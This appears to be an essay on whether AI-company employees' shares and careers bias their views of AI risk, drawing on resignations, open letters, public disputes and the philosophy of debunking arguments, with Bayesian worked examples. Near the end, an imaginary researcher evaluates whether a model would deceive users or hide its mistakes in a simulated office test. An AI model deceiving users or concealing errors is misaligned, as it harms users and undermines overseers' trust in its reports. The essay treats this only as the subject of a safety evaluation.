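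Safety staff can point to real influence over their employers, although the belief that they can do more good from inside is also flattering and convenient. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, so the researchers may be taking credit for some decisions the company would have made anyway.

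Small biases in judging each premise compound. If the four premises are independent and each deserves 70 per cent confidence, the chance that all of them are true is 24 per cent. Someone who gives each premise 85 per cent will put that chance at 52 per cent and can work at the company with a fairly clear conscience.

### Why the argument might be sound

If every safety researcher at one frontier AI company resigned, the company would probably hire people who worried less, and its rivals would carry on. If the whole company closed, its customers and many of its engineers would move to those rivals. The most capable models exist only inside the companies, so researchers who want to study how a model misbehaves before its release must work for the company that built it or get that company's permission.

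In October 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply and compares the two men's lists of what the company has done.

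Amodei's list includes supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, strictly limiting what Anthropic's models will do in biology, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the loss of Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Calvin also lists the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled some of these things better, but says it needed flexibility in its safety policy.

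Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei cites cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. These decisions are evidence against the cynical view that safety is only an excuse for making money. They do not show that Anthropic has made AI safer overall, because that also depends on how much it has sped up its rivals, which neither list measures.

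CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed, but it provides some of the best support for the careful-company argument. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The careful-company argument depends on effects like these, and a person with no shares in the company could reasonably accept it.

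### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh accepted the argument but later came to doubt it. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team, so he was not a safety researcher. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains how well-meaning people at the company could end up doing harm.

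Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects altruistic staff. But if founders and staff think Anthropic is the company most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify weakening a safety rule that might slow it down. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to think it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems. Each step could have been a reasonable response to a faster race. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with making sacrifices, including delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving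 many researchers from capabilities to safety.

His most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to go on distrusting its rivals, because it justifies racing largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. To illustrate with invented numbers how much can depend on this distrust, suppose a careful company would lose control of superintelligence 10 per cent of the time. By competing, it gains a 40 per cent chance of building superintelligence before a less careful rival, but it also speeds up the race, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk of losing control, whoever wins.

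| Risk if a rival gets there first | Reduction from competing | Increase from a faster race | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points safer |
| 20% | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point safer |
| 15% | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point more dangerous |
| 10% | 0 points | 3 points | 3 points more dangerous |

An employee who lowers their estimate of the rival's risk from 20 to 15 per cent must conclude that their own work does harm, even if their opinion of their own company hasn't changed. Zarkesh found this deeply unsettling and describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Employees would have this incentive to stay cynical about rivals even if nobody at Anthropic owned shares.

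Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish figures on how well its base models predict text. AI companies normally guard such figures closely. He calls the decision "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says he also criticised Amodei for devoting a single sentence of an essay to an important OpenAI safety disclosure, presumably this one.

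OpenAI might have made the disclosure out of self-interest. Zarkesh concedes that the company may expect to benefit from rules based on this measure, and that the measure only roughly indicates how much harm a model can do. But even someone with a low opinion of OpenAI should think a little better of it after the disclosure, unless a cynical company would have been just as likely to make it as a sincere one. If nothing a rival could do would improve a person's opinion of it, evidence is no longer affecting that opinion.

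Zarkesh had some doubts while he worked at Anthropic, and even described its culture as a "hive mind", according to IT之家. But he says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. His biases were hard to see at the company because intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues shared them. After leaving, he spent three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety, and journalists.

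Leaving therefore gave him less need to defend his work and changed the evidence he saw. He calls the problem motivated reasoning, but filtered evidence could explain much of it. If so, staff could correct it without resigning. IT之家 reports that he urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company.

His new sources have biases too. Employees of rival companies have a reason to tell a former Anthropic researcher that Anthropic is unfair to them. And if people cannot see their own motives while they are reasoning, they may also misidentify them afterwards. Someone who has publicly left a company might prefer to remember that he was biased there, rather than that he had good reasons he later stopped accepting.

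Another departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, had described the same distrust two months before Zarkesh did. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This distrust may have more to do with how Anthropic began than with incentives. Nolan reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not trustworthy enough and did not take safety seriously enough. People at a company founded for those reasons would be suspicious of OpenAI from the start, and the founders had seen OpenAI from the inside.

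### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic's staff believed no rival would be as responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

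Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four months. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Giving up the shares makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but it does not make him better informed.

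The shares he kept in OpenAI do not explain his behaviour well, though they could in principle give him a reason to damage its competitor. He criticised OpenAI too, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters where the crowd demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would restrict OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was partly a prediction. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Amodei insisted in a television interview that Coxon was not primarily worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, according to MIRI's president, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

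Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

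These statements are hard to reconcile with the theory that owning shares makes people play down danger. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and a senior employee with shares had strong financial reasons to stay quiet. Hubinger also doesn't seem to have adopted his fears to suit the company. Benton, who used to report to him, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

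A shareholder can admit that AI may kill everyone and still accept the argument that a careful company should build it, because the more dangerous AI is, the more the builder's care matters. An employee's stake is most likely to bias their view of whether their own company should keep racing. Hubinger and Coxon acted differently on that question despite agreeing about the danger. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence of independence than his estimate of the chance of extinction, because the admission weakens the case for his own employer.

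Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own the most shares, so if shares alone determined beliefs, they should be the least concerned. However, Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they were probably more worried when they joined than later recruits were. If Marks is right, the pattern suggests that selection influences these beliefs more than money does. It doesn't show whether senior staff would be even more worried without their shares.

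### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

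The statement collected 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted by the programmer akrolsmir (2026). By September it had more than 1,300. That number is less than a seventh of the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an even smaller share of the staff of all the companies whose employees signed. Some employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement, but others may have been busy or cautious.

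At OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, employees who signed the statement were agreeing with their employer rather than dissenting. Both companies endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

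Signing also cost shareholders little, because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down without asking anyone to do so yet. If governments later slowed every company equally, the leading company might benefit, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Zarkesh expects each company's preferences about regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree.

Still, the statement suggests that employees don't all hold the convenient belief that AI is coming anyway. More than a thousand of them evidently thought it was worth developing tools to control the speed of AI, which they would have had no reason to ask for if they thought nothing could affect it. Benton likewise thinks that engineers could build the technical tools for restraint, but that the political will and legal cover for companies to cooperate are missing.

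### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, went further in October 2026 and urged people who put safety first to leave the AI companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the claims that America must build advanced AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals, saying that none of them is ready to do so safely.

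Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, admits to his own motivated reasoning. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. ChatGPT made this too hard to believe. The stake he describes was attachment to his work, so a ban on owning shares would not have removed it.

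He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon called this "almost resignation". This attitude may be a way of avoiding an unpleasant choice, but someone who had correctly concluded that they could not stop the race would behave the same way.

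Bengio has a stake in where these people go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it lacks time and people like his readers. When he wrote this, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He argues that LawZero can choose a safer path because it has no shareholders, and writes that he has never been more confident that we are on a path to AI that humans can control. Like Anthropic, he is claiming that his own organisation is the trustworthy one, and his claim needs the same scrutiny.

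His advice could also make the companies less cautious. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are very worried about AI, and half of those 300 leave. The worried share falls from 30 per cent to 18 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who left might do more good elsewhere, for example by building the outside checks that Benton wants. Whether that outweighs the loss depends on how much influence they had inside the company, which is uncertain. Others stay because they believe they have such influence.

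### Who leaves, and who speaks

Only people who leave write resignation letters. An employee who arrives suspicious and gradually comes to trust the company has nothing to announce. If 2 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 staff turned against it in a year and 4 per cent came to trust it more, about 106 people would have a reason to resign and about 212 would not. The public would hear from people in the first group and might suppose that most employees who changed their minds had lost trust in the company.

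Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that most are content or that doubters find it hard to leave. Those who do leave may still say little, as OpenAI's former staff did when their exit terms barred criticism. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He meant himself as well as the organisation, and he also cited a series of global crises, so VKTR's account of his resignation gives outsiders little to check.

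People who leave also acquire new stakes. Benton, who was about to join METR, recommended that AI companies submit to independent assessments, which METR carries out. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. In both cases the belief probably led to the job, as it did for many people who joined Anthropic. Someone's current employer is therefore weak evidence of what caused their beliefs, whether they left or stayed.

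High pay may even make it easier to disagree in public. Curi reports that the best AI researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are so scarce, and that the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company would be reluctant to fire someone like Hubinger or Marks for an honest post. OpenAI did fire three employees around the same time for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign that it would tolerate only so much dissent. A junior engineer with unvested shares and the same doubts has more to fear from voicing them. Some of the 267 people who signed the July statement anonymously may have been in that position.

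## When a stake is a reason to doubt a belief

When employees stay at an AI company, its critics point to their shares, and when they leave, its defenders can point to their new jobs. Either way, the accuser is making a debunking argument, which means arguing that a belief deserves less confidence because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to a stake, the argument has three premises:

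1. The stake shaped the person's belief.
2. The stake has no connection with whether the belief is true.
3. A belief deserves less confidence if something unconnected with its truth shaped it.

If all three premises are true, the belief deserves less confidence. The mere existence of a stake isn't one of them. Accusers also often don't say whose confidence should fall. An engineer who owns shares might have reason to doubt their own belief that the company is careful, or other people might have reason to give the engineer's opinion less weight. An engineer who has seen good test results could reasonably stay confident, while outsiders who can't see the results could reasonably discount what the engineer says.

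### Whether the stake shaped the belief

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, by the philosopher Ballantyne (2015), examines how people justify calling an opponent biased. Many start from the disagreement itself. They assume they are right and conclude that only bias could explain why a clever, well-informed opponent is wrong. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone, including people who know far more than they do. It is more defensible when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is against the Flat Earth Society, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI in 2040. Other people infer that their opponent must be biased because they themselves are not. Ballantyne distrusts this too, because a biased judgement feels just like an unbiased one, and people find bias in others more readily than in themselves.

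Ballantyne has more sympathy for accusations that start from a known cause of bias, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, a woman thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside her thinks the opposite. She then learns that he is Aksel's father. She can now discount his opinion without assuming that hers is right, because fathers are generally poor judges of their own children's playing. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained not to favour his own students, he may have overcome the bias. She should look for facts like that before she dismisses him.

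Financial stakes have biased published opinions in banking and medicine, so shares in an AI company could plausibly do the same. However, people's theories about bias are rough. Ballantyne cites evidence that they sometimes overestimate how biased others are, and they may blame pay for a bias that comes from working for one side. People who accuse others of bias should also check whether the same cause applies to themselves. If paid campaigners dismiss company staff because the staff's livelihoods depend on a conclusion, others have the same reason to dismiss the campaigners.

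### Whether the stake is connected with the truth

The philosopher White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with an example in which he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. "You only believe that because you work there" might describe such a cause, if working there gave someone access to the test results.

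In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Owning shares in an AI company doesn't make AI any safer, so the shares are an irrelevant influence on their owner's belief that AI is safe.

Stakes in AI timelines are harder to classify. Someone who bought Nvidia shares in 2020 after correctly predicting that language models would improve quickly has a stake because they were right. Some stakes also reward accuracy. An investor who plans to hold shares for twenty years will lose money by overestimating AI, while one who plans to sell next month will gain if other people overestimate it. The debunking argument is strongest when people profit from being believed, whether or not they are right.

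### Whether confidence should fall

Nearly every belief has some irrelevant cause, such as where a person grew up, so if irrelevant causes were enough to undermine a belief, they would undermine almost everything anyone thinks. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an example from his own life. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. A safety researcher who once chose between offers from an AI company and from a nonprofit that wants to stop it could have the same worry.

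According to Vavova, White thinks the worry about influences on our beliefs gets its force from the more familiar fact that other intelligent people disagree. If so, learning of an opponent's stake adds nothing to the disagreement itself. Vavova replies that an influence can be troubling even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed everyone.

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that an influence on a belief is a reason to doubt it mainly when the influence made people break their own rules of reasoning. A pilot who is short of oxygen can reason badly while feeling fine. If she calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices she is flying high enough that she may be short of oxygen, she should trust the calculation less, even if it is correct. For the same reason, Oxford students who accepted their teachers' arguments despite flaws they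 would have spotted elsewhere should lose confidence, and so should an employee who forgives a gap in their own company's safety report that they would condemn in a rival's.

But perhaps Oxford and Harvard taught different standards of good argument, and the students at each applied them perfectly. Elga argues that Cohen would then have no special reason for doubt, and could think himself lucky to have gone to the right university. If he did have reason for doubt, nobody could reasonably hold an opinion after learning that a coin toss had determined how they would form it. People who work on AI may also have different standards. Some give weight mainly to experiments on existing models, while others trust arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. If they learned these standards at work, Elga's view allows both groups to keep using them.

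Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, finds this too permissive. If God had given people their standards of reasoning, they would have much less to worry about if God had chosen the right standards out of benevolence than if God had tossed coins, though they couldn't independently check the standards in either case. Schechter explains the difference by arguing that people need some account, even if only from their own perspective, of why their standards would be reliable. An engineer whose mistakes make programs crash has such an account, but a forecaster whose predictions nobody will score until 2040 may not, and on Schechter's view should usually be less confident as a result.

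Vavova proposes a rule that is easier to apply. People should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that reason must not depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Vavova imagines a participant in an experiment who reads some data and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to prime half of the participants to find the data convincing. The participant can't conclude from the quality of the data that she was in the other half, because she may have misjudged that quality.

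With a few assumptions, one can calculate how much confidence she should lose. For example, primed participants might always end up convinced, while the others are convinced 90 per cent of the time if the therapy works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A convinced participant who started at even odds and knows that nobody primed her should be 90 per cent sure that the therapy works. If she knows only that half the participants were primed, her chance of being convinced was 95 per cent if the therapy works and 55 per cent if it doesn't, so she should be only 63 per cent sure.

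By Vavova's rule, Cohen probably does have a problem. He thought the two universities were equally good at finding philosophical truth, and if there is a right answer, one of them was leading its students to the wrong one. But he could have kept his belief if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to persuade students with bad arguments. The safety researcher with two job offers can apply the same test. If both employers seemed equally good places to learn the truth about AI, and almost everyone who joins either one adopts its views, the researcher should be less sure of the beliefs they formed there. If only one employer lets its staff study unreleased models, that is a reason to trust its staff more, regardless of what they concluded.

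Vavova rejects a stricter rule, that people should give up any belief unless they can independently show that they are reliable, because it leads to doubting everything. Under the milder rule, a stake undermines a belief only if there is evidence that stakes of that kind lead people into error on questions of that kind. There is plenty of such evidence about sponsored drug trials. There is much less about AI forecasts, and specialists with a stake in AI forecast AI test scores better than superforecasters did.

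### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. Vavova mentions someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. They have lost their reason for believing it, but they need an atlas to find out that the capital is Augusta. If the hypnotist had chosen Augusta, the belief would have been true, and they would have had just as much reason to doubt it.

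The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made nearly the opposite mistake. He held that people with good reasons for a belief can ignore how they came to hold it, and count it as luck that their upbringing led them to the truth. Vavova answers that evidence of one's own error also counts as evidence, so people who learn that they may have misjudged their reasons can't simply consult the same reasons again.

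The source of a claim matters less when people can check the reasons for it. OpenAI had a great deal to gain from solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but a computer has checked the proof, so the company's motives are no reason to doubt it. When a company says it has tested a model thoroughly and found nothing alarming, outsiders have only its word, so its motives matter a lot. Most arguments about AI fall somewhere in between. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the figures are accurate, but may have to rely on the author's judgement of how plausible a premise is and on the author's honesty about awkward facts. The author's stake is a good reason to be wary of the parts that depend on trust, but not to reject the parts the reader has checked.

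Ballantyne points out that judging a source biased helps people cope with more information than they could ever verify. Someone who skips an essay because its author owns shares may be using their time sensibly, but they have not found out that the essay is wrong.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

When outsiders can't check an expert's reasons, they can treat the opinion itself as evidence, like the result of a medical test. In the following example, a listener starts out thinking that the risk from a new AI system is equally likely to be low or high. One expert is independent, and the other has a stake in the risk being low.

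| | Independent expert | Expert with a stake in low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "low risk" if risk is low | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of saying "low risk" if risk is high | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of low risk after hearing "low risk" | 82% | 62% |
| Probability of high risk after hearing "high risk" | 89% | 95% |

When the independent expert says "low risk", the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the listener should be 82 per cent sure that the risk is low. When the interested expert says it, the ratio is only 0.98/0.6, or 1.6, so the listener should be 62 per cent sure. But a warning is stronger evidence when it comes from the interested expert, who would hardly ever say "high risk" if the risk were low. The ratio for a warning is 0.4/0.02, or 20, from the interested expert and 0.8/0.1, or 8, from the independent one.

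The interested expert is still the worse guide overall. If low and high risk are equally common, the interested expert is right 69 per cent of the time and the independent expert 85 per cent. The interested expert also fails to warn about most of the dangerous systems.

The interested expert's reassurance is weak evidence that the risk is low, but it is not evidence that it is high. Even if the expert said "low risk" regardless of the facts, a listener who started at 50 per cent would stay there. The reassurance should make people more worried only if the expert offers it more often when the risk is high than when it is low.

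An expert's knowledge can make up for their stake in the answer. If the interested expert has seen internal test results, and so says "low risk" only 20 per cent of the time when the risk is high, their reassurance justifies 83 per cent confidence that the risk is low, slightly more than the independent expert's does.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any expert. The calculation also requires the listener to know which conclusion the stake favours, and people sometimes disagree about that.

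### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. He heads a company that makes its money from AI, so he seemed to be arguing against his own interests. If he was, his warning is like the interested expert's in the table and deserves more weight than an independent expert's.

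In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Regulation could protect its lead, and calling for regulation may also be good publicity, since it suggests that the product is powerful enough to need special laws. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

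David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI czar, doubted that any new regulation was needed. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. To discipline the industry, he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, to a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". When Amodei set out his proposals in more detail in November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests, for instance through rules that small competitors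 can't afford to follow.

If Sacks is right, Amodei has a stake in saying that the risk is high. An expert with that stake, at the strength used in the table, would say "high risk" 98 per cent of the time if the risk were high and 60 per cent of the time if it were low. A listener who heard the warning should then be only 62 per cent sure that the risk is high, instead of 95. A listener who finds the two readings equally plausible should average the chances of a warning under each. Amodei would then give the warning 69 per cent of the time if the risk is high and 31 per cent if it is low, so the listener should be 69 per cent sure that it is high, well below the 89 per cent that an independent expert's warning would support.

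Sacks's question does not settle which reading is correct, because asking for a law instead of slowing down voluntarily is consistent with both. Someone who sincerely feared that reckless rivals would race ahead would ask for rules that bind everyone, and so would someone who wanted to hold those rivals back. The details of the rules are more informative. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), they would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Paperwork and testing might be hardest on small companies, as the capture theory predicts, but the waiting period would affect the leading company first.

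Sacks has stakes of his own, as an investor and as someone who helped shape the policy that Amodei wants to change. Even if his accusation is correct, it is mainly a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules. It has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because an executive can try to profit from a real danger.

### Mechanize and MIRI

In November 2025, the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, replied to critics who say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, does not provide the evidence a reader would expect from its title.

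When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the discussion was about money. One commenter suspected motivated reasoning, because Mechanize's founders stood to make a fortune from faster AI. Another answered that the same logic applied to Yudkowsky's salary, because MIRI might lose its donors if it announced that the danger from AI was small. This commenter argued that Mechanize's founders could use their technical skills to make AI safer instead, while MIRI's leaders would struggle to find other work. Others disagreed. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could presumably go back, and a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff could start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares. But a founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire if the company succeeded.

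Both sides then offered evidence about their own motives. One of the essay's authors conceded that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky did. But he pointed to hundreds of comments and posts, going back to at least 2023, in which he questioned the case for doom before he planned to start an AI company. Yudkowsky said he had received a gift of cryptocurrency that was partly meant to make him feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who was paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that making it safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he decided that safety research would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public.

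A stake can't have created a belief that the person already held. But it can make the belief harder to give up, because someone who has founded a company on an opinion has much more to lose by abandoning it than he had as a commentator. Another participant argued that the author's history was good evidence against deliberate deception but not against self-deception. Yudkowsky's record shows that he will change course even when it might upset a funder. But both of his changes were towards greater alarm, so they are weaker evidence that he would say so if he came to think the danger had shrunk.

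Each side in this exchange found a plausible cause of bias in the other and a reason to think it had avoided bias itself. Nobody could show whose stake had the greater influence. One participant regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with the substance of the essay. Readers can assess the arguments in both the essay and the book without knowing anyone's salary. A later commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay did address its substance, objecting to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. This is the kind of dispute about standards that Elga describes, and the two sides would probably still disagree about it if none of them were paid.

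### When everyone has a stake

Listeners can still learn something when every speaker has a stake. A campaigner might have as strong a stake in high risk as the expert has in low risk. If each says what suits them, their statements cancel out and the listener stays at 50 per cent. But if both say that the risk is low, the campaigner's statement has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the expert's has a ratio of 1.6. Together they make the listener 97 per cent sure that the risk is low, slightly more than the 95 per cent that agreement between two independent experts would justify. This assumes that the campaigner and the expert reached their opinions separately.

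Agreement is much weaker evidence when people's stakes favour the same answer, as they mostly do on whether powerful AI is near. If two people each have a stake in short timelines, of the same strength as in the table, and both say that timelines are short, the ratio is 1.6 multiplied by itself, or about 2.7. A listener who started at even odds should then be only 73 per cent sure that timelines are short.

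Often the listener won't know enough about a stake to quantify it. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the worry can still give people a practical reason to address it. For example, a government that can't tell whether a company's reassurances are biased might pay for tests whose results the company doesn't control.

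Ignoring everyone with a stake would be worse than giving their views less weight. Vavova observes that people who set aside everything they believe have no basis left for judging whether they are wrong. A government that ignored every expert with a stake would have a milder form of this problem, because it would lose the advice of most people who understand AI. It would have to rely on its own officials, who also have careers and reputations to protect.

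## Methods for checking one's own judgement

People who wonder whether a stake has affected their judgement can compare the judgement with something their wishes can't easily change, such as a measurement or a rule written down earlier. This is more promising than asking themselves whether they feel biased, which is how people usually begin. That question seldom helps, because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning.

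### Why looking inward is not enough

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, but students in a second class also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. They did not rate themselves better than their classmates on faults that people notice in themselves, such as putting off work.

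In another experiment, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with their peers on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had done so. Some of the other 60 were surely right. But at most 45 of 91 people can be above their group's median, so if these students were typical of Stanford, at least 34 had overrated themselves and at least 15 of those denied it.

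Pronin (2007) explains in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people look for bias by introspection, although bias mostly works unconsciously. An employee who finds no greed in her thoughts has therefore learned very little about whether she is biased.

*Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. People without this blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases. An employee who says "I know my shares make me biased" is being candid, but saying so doesn't make her judgement of AI progress more reliable.

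### Imagining the opposite result

Applying the methods to one case is the easiest way to see what they can do. Ruth is an imaginary safety researcher at a frontier AI company. She has $2 million in unvested shares, which she will lose if she leaves within two years. Her managers want to know whether the company's next model is safe to release, meaning that it won't deceive its users in ways that could cause serious harm.

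From her work on earlier models, Ruth was 75 per cent sure that a new model was safe. The model then passed a test of simulated office jobs that gave it chances to hide its mistakes. She thinks a safe model would certainly pass and an unsafe one would pass one time in six. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises her odds from 3:1 to 18:1 and makes her about 95 per cent sure.

Ruth can first ask what she would have thought of this test if the model had failed it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this method in two experiments. In one, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible. Likewise, Babcock's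 exercise of listing the weaknesses of one's own case worked, but Spamann's reminder to be neutral did not.

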